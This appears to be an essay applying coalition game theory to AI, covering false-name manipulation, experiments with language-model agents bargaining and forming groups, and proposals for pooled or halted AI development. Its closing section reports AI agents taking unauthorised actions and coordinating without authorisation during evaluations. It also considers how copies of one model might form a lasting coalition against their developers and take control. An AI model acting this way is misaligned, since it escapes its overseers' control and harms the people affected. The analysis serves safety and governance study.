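An operator on an open network can run several copies of an agent under different names, and the other agents may not know that the same operator runs them. *Coalitional games in open anonymous environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) showed that this can undermine the usual ways of dividing a gain, including the core and the Shapley value. Agents can also undermine these methods by posing together as a single agent or by hiding some of their skills.

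Suppose a job pays 9 and requires coding, testing and data. Agent A can code and test, and agent B has the data. Neither can do the job alone, so the Shapley value gives them 4.5 each. If A registers a second agent to do the testing, the job appears to need three agents, who get 3 each, and A collects 6. Paying 3 for each skill removes the incentive to register the extra agent, because A then gets 6 either way.

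The anonymity-proof core contains only rules for dividing the gain that withstand all three kinds of manipulation. This requirement can have drawbacks. Suppose A has a model, and B and C each have a dataset. The model makes 10 when combined with either dataset and no more with both. If all three take part openly, the only division in the core gives A the whole 10, because A can always use the other dataset instead.

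But B and C could pose as a single agent with one dataset. They would then seem as indispensable as A, and might get 5. The rule can make this unprofitable only by paying nothing for a lone dataset, even when there really is only one, because nobody can tell the two cases apart. An honest owner of a lone dataset would then have no reason to supply it.

Sometimes no rule meets all the requirements, so Yokoo and colleagues also propose a looser version, the least anonymity-proof core, which is never empty. *A Compact Representation Scheme for Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Ohta, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2006) develops another version that always selects exactly one solution. Yokoo and colleagues suggest that some manipulations may be too hard to compute, but A needs almost no computation to see that it would gain by using a second name.

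The distillation campaigns that Anthropic alleged suggest that false identities can be cheap to create in large numbers. If every agent had to name a verified operator, A could not present its second agent as unrelated. A non-refundable fee of more than 1.5 per identity would also make the second identity unprofitable, but it would keep out honest agents that expected to earn less than the fee. Neither measure would stop B and C from agreeing in private to hide a dataset, which they can do even if they have different operators.

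## Experiments with language-model agents

Coalition theory assumes that players will take any deal that raises their payoff. People often don't bargain this way, and language models learn from human writing, so experiments with people are a useful baseline for judging AI agents.

### How people bargain in threes

Shinoda and Funaki's students formed the full coalition much less often when the core was empty, but in most of those games the third player added nothing to the best pair. Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2021) avoided this problem in *Equal division among the few*, where any two players could share 260 points and all three could share 300, so the third player always added 40. The core was still empty, because each pair was worth more than 200 points, two thirds of the total. The 108 participants played 20 rounds in changing groups of three. A randomly chosen player proposed a coalition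 and a division, and if anyone included in it refused, one of the other two made the next proposal.

Players formed a pair in 623 of 720 cases and the full coalition in 96, while one group ran out of time. Half of the participants played a version in which everyone received 100 extra points regardless of the outcome. In theory this makes no difference, but it meant that excluded players still received something. Pairs formed 78% of the time without the extra points and 95% with them. Funaki and colleagues suggest that the extra points made players feel less guilty about leaving someone out. Even without the extra points, the share of pairs rose from 60% in the first five rounds to 94% in the last five.

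By the last round, over 80% of pairs in one version and all pairs in the other split their points equally. Purely self-interested players could also settle on an unequal split. If every proposer kept 156 points and offered 104, a player who refused would have an even chance of making the next proposal, and otherwise an even chance of being the partner in it. Refusing would be worth ½ × 156 + ¼ × 104 = 104 points on average, so the player might as well accept.

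When the players were unequal, experience instead made equal splits less common. In Shinoda and Funaki's games, one player always had stronger potential partnerships than the other two. Of the 367 full coalitions that formed, 148 split the proceeds equally, mostly in the early rounds, before players had learned to use their bargaining power. One game had a single stable division, of 70, 30 and 20, and only one of its 31 full coalitions chose it. When the core, the set of stable divisions, was large enough to include the equal split, all 109 full coalitions chose a division in the core.

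The two weaker players often competed to offer the strongest one a better deal and overlooked the option of pairing with each other. In 145 of the deals between the strongest and the weakest player, the two weaker players would both have earned more by pairing up and splitting the proceeds equally. A program that checked all three pairs would have found this alternative immediately.

The bargaining rules mattered too. In 2012, John Nash and colleagues used the same ten games but had players vote for one of themselves to divide the proceeds, and nearly every group formed the full coalition. Their groups also stayed together from round to round, so a player who was greedy in one round risked punishment in the next. Shinoda and Funaki found that keeping groups together made full coalitions clearly more common only when players could also chat. The rules chosen for a group of AI agents may therefore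 influence who is left out as much as the value of each coalition does.

### Language models choosing their groups

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, April 2026) describes an experiment in which six language-model agents had to sort themselves into groups to answer a question. The agents ran on three models from 2024, with two agents each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, and had different scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, every agent compared its own group with the alternatives, and one agent that wanted to move did so. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds.

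Guo and colleagues ran 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods. Their own method, Coalition-of-Thought, is a prompt that takes an agent through five steps. The agent lists the members' skills, looks for gaps that members could fill for each other, estimates how well each group would perform, considers the cost of coordinating, and then states its preference. They compared this with simpler prompts and with two methods that didn't ask the agents to reason about groups:

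| Method | Stable groupings | Same preference when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | – |
| Each agent joins the group that pays it most | 52.1% | 71% |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 64% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% |
| Several lines of reasoning and a majority vote | 62.7% | 79% |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 86% |

Guo and colleagues argue that consistency matters more for stability than good judgement does. They estimate that a typical episode has about five close decisions, where an agent would make the same choice again 86% of the time, and ten easy ones, where it would do so 98% of the time. If consistent agents reach a stable grouping in 90% of cases, the chance of stability is at least 0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90, or about 35%. The observed rate was twice as high, so the bound is loose. Stability fell as the number of agents grew, from 82.3% with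 four agents to 57.2% with ten.

These figures measure Nash stability, which requires only that no single agent would gain by joining another group or working alone. They don't show whether a grouping is in the core, because two agents might still gain by leaving together.

Guo and colleagues measured stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, instead of calculating whether they would gain by moving. An agent that always gives the same wrong answer can therefore count as stable, which may help explain why stability tracked consistency so closely.

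The payoffs themselves give a very different result. The study's formula values a group of k members at the average of its best score in each skill, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3, and splits this value equally among the members. By this formula, each of the six agents would receive between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, at most 0.20 in a pair, and even less in a larger group. Of the 203 ways to divide the six agents into groups, the only stable one has every agent working alone, and it is also the only one in the core.

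Yet with Coalition-of-Thought, the average group had 2.1 members. If the formula is right, every agent that shared a group would have gained by leaving it. The formula also can't explain the results for the second method in the table. If it were right, agents that joined whichever group gave them the highest payoff would all have ended up alone, and the grouping would always have been stable.

The agents may have had good reasons to prefer groups, because a group could combine its members' skills and the agents had to judge the coordination cost themselves. But the study's evidence that a structured prompt makes a model's stated preferences more consistent is stronger than its evidence that models form the coalitions theory predicts.

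### How models divide the gains

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. If one player valued blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90, both could gain if the first traded blue chips for the second's green ones. Players took turns to propose a trade to the other two. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them at random to make the trade.

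Qian and colleagues then gave the same chips and values to separate groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents were programs written for this game that revised their estimates of the other players' values after each response. With three colours of chip, people captured 59% of the largest possible joint gain and GPT-4o captured 62%. Across all versions of the game, Gemini captured 42–45% and the Bayesian agents 74–80%.

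People and GPT-4o earned similar amounts in different ways. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have earned them little or cost them money. Other copies of the same model usually accepted these offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and were often refused, but still earned the most. The language models also tended to commit their chips early, so they could not accept better offers later.

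An agent that concedes this readily would be easy to bring into a pool and easy to lure away. If the first accepted agreement were final, such agents would probably settle quickly. If they could reopen the deal, an excluded agent might offer a member a large share to switch sides, and the member might well accept. That would restart the cycle of offers expected when the core is empty.

Qian and colleagues didn't test this. Players traded chips but couldn't form lasting coalitions, so they had none to leave. Each group also contained only one type of player, so the results don't show how much a generous model would lose to a harder bargainer. The models were old here too, dating from May 2024. The researchers also tried the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but these couldn't reliably propose valid trades.

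### Enforcing a rule against the strongest member

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) placed frontier models from 2026 in a simulated dispute over Greenland to study whether an alliance can restrain its most powerful member. A safety pact would face the same difficulty if its largest developer broke the rules, especially if the other members depended on it for chips.

In their theory, each ally decides whether to help enforce a rule or stay quiet. Enforcement costs K in total, which the enforcing allies share. If n others are already enforcing, an ally joins them when

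B − K/(n + 1) > W − sn,

where B is what it gains by upholding the rule, W is what it gains by avoiding a confrontation, and s is the embarrassment it suffers for each ally that acts while it stays quiet. (This leaves out a further term for loyalty to the victim.) If B is 2, K is 6, W is 1 and s is 0.2, an ally joins once three others have. Below that threshold, nobody wants to go first.

Here the reward for joining rises as more members join, whereas in the five-lab safety pact it falls. Part of the reason is that an ally that stays quiet gets none of the benefit B, even if the others uphold the rule. If it did benefit, as outsiders do from a safety pact, it would wait for nine others to act instead of three. The threshold therefore depends heavily on whether members can keep the benefits of enforcement to themselves.

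Adl and Williams ran 3,604 games with eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The models took the roles of the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions, such as making an offer, appealing to an institution or threatening force.

To test the threshold, Adl and Williams instructed the Russia player to act as a spoiler in some games. They expected this to undermine enforcement and increase escalation, but in the English-language games escalation fell from 22.2% of actions to 16.1%. They suggest that an obvious spoiler may have encouraged the other players to show restraint, and conclude that the result supports the threshold mechanism but not its predicted direction. This conclusion is too generous to the theory, because a prediction compatible with either result is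 a weak test. The simulation also treated NATO as a single player, so it couldn't show how many allies have to act before the rest will join.

A more basic problem is that many of the archived games are mock runs, which a stand-in program produced instead of the models. The archive holds 3,615 game files, including some reruns. Adl and Williams classify 2,185 as containing real model responses, 1,160 as mock runs, and 270 as uncertain. They therefore base their main conclusions on the English-language games, but that sample still includes 317 mock games and 70 uncertain ones.

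The mock runs affect one of the study's main findings. The United States gained concessions without coercion in 58 games, but 49 of these were in Danish or Chinese, and Adl and Williams classified no games in either language as real. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about how frontier models negotiate, and even weaker evidence about when an alliance can enforce its rules.

### Prompts, copies and stakes

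Prompts and randomness settings can change the models' behaviour a great deal. In the Greenland simulation, escalation rose from 10.7% of actions to 28.6% when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. It was 10.9% when the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, making a model's word choice more random reduced stability from 73.2% to 41.5% with the same prompt. But when Qian and colleagues prompted models to generate several proposals and choose among them, the models' gains increased little.

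Companies will write their own instructions for the AI agents that negotiate for them, so the agents may differ more than these experiments suggest. Qian and colleagues cite a study by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated on their behalf. The results varied more than when people negotiated directly. A pool might therefore hold together in testing but break up once one member tells its agent to bargain harder.

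Many of the experiments also put copies of one model together, though rival developers' agents would probably run on different models. With Coalition-of-Thought, groupings were stable 81.2% of the time when all six agents were Claude and 78.5% when all were GPT-4, compared with 73.2% for the mixed set. But all-Llama groupings were stable only 62.3% of the time, and the mixed set answered more questions correctly than any set of copies. Copies may agree on a division more easily because they reason alike, but they could also all spot the same opportunity to defect.

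The players had little at stake. People earned an average of about $12 in Qian and colleagues' experiment and 1,900 yen (about $13) in Shinoda and Funaki's. An equal split is easier to accept when holding out could earn a player only a few dollars than when companies are dividing billions. A language model's payoff may be only a number in its prompt, and how hard the model pursues it depends on its training and instructions.

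In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that many AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation had coordinated without authorisation. But being able to coordinate doesn't mean that agents can agree on how to divide a gain. Guo and colleagues point out that earlier work on dividing rewards among language models, such as Shapley-Coop, estimates what each member contributes to a fixed team. It doesn't let members leave for a better offer.

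Funaki and colleagues' game would offer a simple, direct test of the core with current models. Researchers could keep the full coalition's value at 300 points and compare games where each pair is worth 260, which leaves the core empty, with games where each pair is worth 190, which makes an equal three-way split stable. They could then calculate from the payoffs whether any pair would gain by leaving, without relying on the agents' stated preferences.

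The most important feature of an experiment with agents would be letting them reopen a deal. Both experiments with people made agreements final, so they show which coalition forms first but not how long it would last. If excluded agents could keep making offers, pairs that split equally might last because both members thought the split was fair, or they might break up as soon as one member got a better offer. Running the game with copies of one model, and then with different models under different instructions, would show whether any stability persists when the agents reason differently.

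## Does pooling concentrate power or spread it?

Experiments with small groups can't show whether a pool of companies or states would last for years, so predictions about whether one AI power will emerge or several rest mainly on reasoning about incentives. One argument is that pools are fragile, so several groups will keep control of AI and continue to race each other. The opposing argument is that pools entrench their members until one bloc absorbs or outruns everyone else.

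### The fragility argument

Members may be able to take a lot with them when they leave. Khanna, Gulati and Nohria argued that partners can race to learn from each other and then quit. Their argument applies to pools that share data, weights or training methods, but not to pooled chips. There may also be a way to stop members from taking the weights. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founding member a part, so that nobody can leave with a working copy.

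There may also be no way to divide the gains that satisfies every group, as in Aivazian and Callen's example of the factories and the laundry. This problem applies to pools formed to win a fixed prize. Coase's solution was a binding contract, which companies can use more easily than states.

Pacts between states are also hard to enforce. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, summarise an argument that global coordination can't get far while private firms hold the data on what models can do, rivalry rules out binding commitments, and international institutions can't enforce anything. On this view, only a cross-border crisis would change this. Of the twenty jurisdictions they surveyed, none of which has a frontier developer, sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas of AI safety, but only 22% of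 all the provisions were in binding law. They reply to the argument that countries can close many gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement.

Even a pact that holds may not stop the race, because outsiders carry on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They propose making the pact global, using rewards and sanctions.

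Even if all these premises are true and every pool breaks up, power would still be concentrated if one developer got far ahead by itself. The fragility argument therefore also depends on trailing developers continuing to catch up, as they have so far with public models.

### The entrenchment argument

The main economic premise is that scale gives developers an advantage. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that frontier AI tends towards a natural monopoly because training a model costs a great deal while serving one more customer costs little. This argument fits pools that share chips or pay for joint training runs. The paper cites the $500 billion Stargate project and Amazon's stake in Anthropic as evidence, but these show only that investors expect a lasting advantage. It also notes that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly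 close to the frontier while spending less.

The argument also assumes that outsiders lose. Abecassis and colleagues think a country without frontier AI must either depend on foreign models or be weak without them. In June 2026, Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, the more limited public version (Winter-Levy 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). The government later lifted the restrictions.

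This premise applies to pools that keep their best models to themselves, and it matters less when cheap alternatives are nearly as good. Winter-Levy calls the gap between the best models and these alternatives the "frontier premium". If the premium is small, an excluded country can download an open model and lose little.

The most far-reaching premise is that a lead in AI can be used to gain a larger one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might quickly go on to build superintelligence. The project could then automate almost the whole economy, disarm other powers and stop anyone else from catching up, which would make its governing board something like a world government. How likely this is depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long it lasts and how much the project relies on outsiders.

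Bottlenecks could slow the leader, as Forethought acknowledges, and competitors might soon catch up. A company's own government could take it over before it became too powerful. Other countries could threaten war against a leading state, or refuse to supply it with parts for making chips. But a consortium of governments would be harder to restrain in these ways, especially if it included the whole chip supply chain. The premise therefore fits a broad pool of states better than a pool of companies, and a broader pool leaves fewer outsiders who could check it.

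### A single Western project

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a joint project between the United States, its democratic allies and leading Western companies. The allies would include the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several EU countries. Members would pool money, chips, researchers and energy to build computing clusters that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

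The project would start with a pilot. If that went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps exclusively for a time, so companies that wanted to train frontier models would have to join. Belfield acknowledges that this could reduce frontier development "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

An ally that left would lose access to the models, because the clusters would be in the United States under American security. It could still withhold what it supplies, as the Netherlands could with its chipmaking machines. The allies might also start their own project, but Belfield considers this very much a second-best option, partly because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence.

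The United States has more to gain by leaving. It needs its allies' money and chips to build the project, but once the trained models are on American soil, it could keep them. Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions and only consult its allies, so their main protection would be the threat to withdraw, which weakens if the project stops needing them.

A joint project would exclude China. Belfield argues that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from such a project than from a purely American one, because a US president would struggle to win over allies and companies in secret. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) instead predicts that China would speed up its own development and try harder to steal the model weights. Both predictions are guesses about how Chinese leaders would react. Combining Western computing power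 might give the United States a longer lead and more time to slow down later, but bureaucracy could use up some of that lead. If China centralised too, the two blocs would still be racing each other.

A US-led consortium of allies, Pax Silica, already exists. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reported in June on American plans to expand it. But joining a consortium commits a government to much less than helping to pay for a shared frontier model.

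### Shared international ownership

Forethought's 2026 proposal would give the allies formal votes. It is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications system. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pool capital and computing power, hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and ban frontier training outside the project.

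The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders, and any four founders could block a major decision.

Votes alone wouldn't stop the United States from seizing the project's data centres, half of which would be on its territory. Founders would therefore also hold parts of the encrypted weights and have access to kill switches. With these safeguards, the United States would gain less by leaving. But if any founder could use the kill switch alone, each could threaten to shut the project down unless it got better terms.

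Outside countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap but restricted access, the right to trade in AI products, and a share in 10% of the equity. Those that didn't agree would be shut out of AI-related trade. As in Nordhaus's climate clubs, a country could escape the penalty by complying.

The original Intelsat held together for decades. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes in 1964, on the understanding that members would renegotiate later. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. The new terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40%. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, then faced competition from regional systems and fibre-optic cables, and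 was privatised in 2001. In this case, pooling entrenched the members until outsiders found other ways to provide the service.

Renegotiation would be harder with AGI. Forethought's draft treaty calls for permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. But by then the United States might no longer need its partners, which creates the commitment problem Fearon described. The kill switches and encryption would also have to withstand a government using very capable AI to look for ways around them.

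*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes relying on property rights instead of a treaty. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments worldwide, including America's rivals, could buy shares. A single country might own up to 20% of a company. Investors could sell their shares but couldn't take the technology, so the main danger is that the host government seizes the company. Bostrom hopes that powerful shareholders would resist this, and suggests putting data centres in several countries, which could seize the ones on their territory in return. A stake could also make a rival less desperate to win, as with stakes between competing labs, but a 20% stake would leave most of the motive to race.

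People too poor to invest would gain much less. Bostrom compares the proposal with a US government project owned equally by all Americans, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1. The US project would score about 0.96 across the world's population, while global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. But these figures measure financial stakes, and control could be much more concentrated. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry 1,000 votes and others carry one. If 1% of the shares were of the first kind, that 1% would have 91% of the votes.

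Bostrom leaves open whether there would be one company or several. If there were one, governments could hinder its competitors and let it buy them, which would concentrate development even though ownership was widespread. Having several would be closer to how the industry works now.

### A pool of middle powers

Abecassis and colleagues want countries other than the United States and China to build frontier models together. Members would pool computing power, researchers and data, and share the results under licence. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips, about 7% of the American total.

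The pool would need to grow quickly. Five planned EU facilities should each have over 100,000 AI chips by 2027, but the blueprint projects that a leading cluster will cost nearly $21 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. The 2028 figure is close to the EU's total commitment when the blueprint appeared, a little over €20 billion. Abecassis and colleagues therefore suggest betting on new methods instead of trying to match American spending.

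They are more optimistic about talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates the talent the pool could count on, because it includes people who left those countries long ago and now work for American companies. Citations are also an imperfect guide to who can build a frontier model.

Members that supply the chip industry have the most to gain by leaving, since the United States could offer them guaranteed access to its models in exchange for their cooperation. The pool would also depend on American chips, so the United States could weaken it without winning over any member. Winter-Levy considers controlling a bottleneck in the supply chain a more robust strategy than pooling, because it would be useful in almost any future. But many countries have no such bottleneck, and a pool may be their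 only way to gain influence.

A successful pool would add another AI power and give other countries another supplier. It would also add a competitor to the race, which raises the risk of catastrophe in Gan's model. A weak competitor would probably raise that risk less than an equal one.

Middle powers could cooperate without building a frontier model. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that together they can keep a meaningful choice of technology, even though none can match the United States or China alone. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, describes them as independent evaluators and as neutral parties that could verify agreements. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports growing recognition of the need to cooperate and calls for Britain to help lead the effort.

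### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop development towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Members would share the burden of restraint and information to check one another's compliance, but not their models. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so repeating it would be illegal. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

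The agreement would also restrict research, because better methods reduce the computing power that a given capability requires. Scher and colleagues estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now needs 10²⁴ operations to train would need 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without approval.

Either country might secretly break the agreement to gain a decisive lead if it thought it could control the result. The United States would also give up its present lead by joining. Existing chips would remain in use, so a member that left could restart development quickly. Scher and colleagues rely on inspections and on leaders coming to fear superintelligence enough to keep to the agreement, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet.

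Other countries would be safer if the halt prevented a catastrophe, but they couldn't free ride by continuing to develop AI. The coalition would withhold chips from countries that stayed out and could impose sanctions or take stronger measures against anyone who tried to build superintelligence. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that ran the agreement. The halt would therefore entrench their authority over AI, while preventing either from using a more advanced system to dominate the other.

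Forethought has suggested less demanding alternatives. One would limit only the most dangerous capabilities, particularly the ability to do AI research. In another, the United States would pause frontier development for a month once AI crossed agreed thresholds, and invite other countries to draft treaties. A one-month pause would give members little time to cheat, but it would do little good unless it led to treaties.

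### Stable pools can be dangerous

A pool can be stable without benefiting anyone outside it. A single project might hold together because it is powerful enough to ignore outsiders, or because its weaker members have no alternative.

Forethought concluded very tentatively in 2024 that centralising Western AI development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Someone inside a single project could give its AI secret loyalties, and fewer independent experts would be able to discover them. The project would also face less pressure to sell its best systems to the public. Its founders could require it to share access and submit to oversight, but a later government could drop those rules more easily than a company could ignore its competitors.

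Several AI projects can expose one another's misconduct and compete on safety as well as speed. They can also cut corners to stay ahead, and each additional project makes it more likely that someone will build a system that escapes control. Forethought thinks regulation could reduce racing between Western companies without merging them. If it can't, the case for a single project becomes much stronger.

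The 2026 note instead tentatively favours an international project over both a purely American one and regulated private companies. It puts more weight on having time to slow down during a rapid advance, and it relies on the other founders to restrain the United States. So the disagreement depends largely on whether checks written before AGI would still work afterwards. Scher and colleagues defend their halt on similar grounds. It would give governments new surveillance powers, but they think continuing to race could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people.

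A fragile pool can still be useful. Forethought suggests that America's allies form a coalition before negotiating with Washington, to demand a real say in a joint project. The coalition might dissolve as soon as the United States made a good offer, but it would already have helped its members get that offer. Similarly, a halt that broke down after five years might have given researchers time to make AI safer, though the race could resume with more chips than before.

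### Could AI agents form the lasting coalition?

In all these proposals, the members are states or companies, and they pool AI. But AI agents might work together against their developers. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each published accounts of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. An agent can break the rules alone, so METR's finding that agents coordinated during an OpenAI evaluation is closer to evidence of a coalition.

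None of this shows that agents can keep a coalition going after a test ends. They would need computing power that their developers couldn't switch off, and a way to recognise and trust one another later. And agents in an evaluation may cooperate only because it helps them with the task.

Coalition theory gives one reason to think that a single project could make it easier for AI agents to form a stable coalition. Copies of one model would do most of the project's work, and if they all wanted the same outcome in the world, they wouldn't have to divide the gain, so no group of them would do better by leaving. This wouldn't hold if each copy cared only about its own score, and agents from different developers might still have to bargain.

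Forethought's argument about world government assumes that developers can align AGI with the goals they choose. If that assumption is wrong, giving the allies more votes on the project's board wouldn't prevent the agents from taking control.
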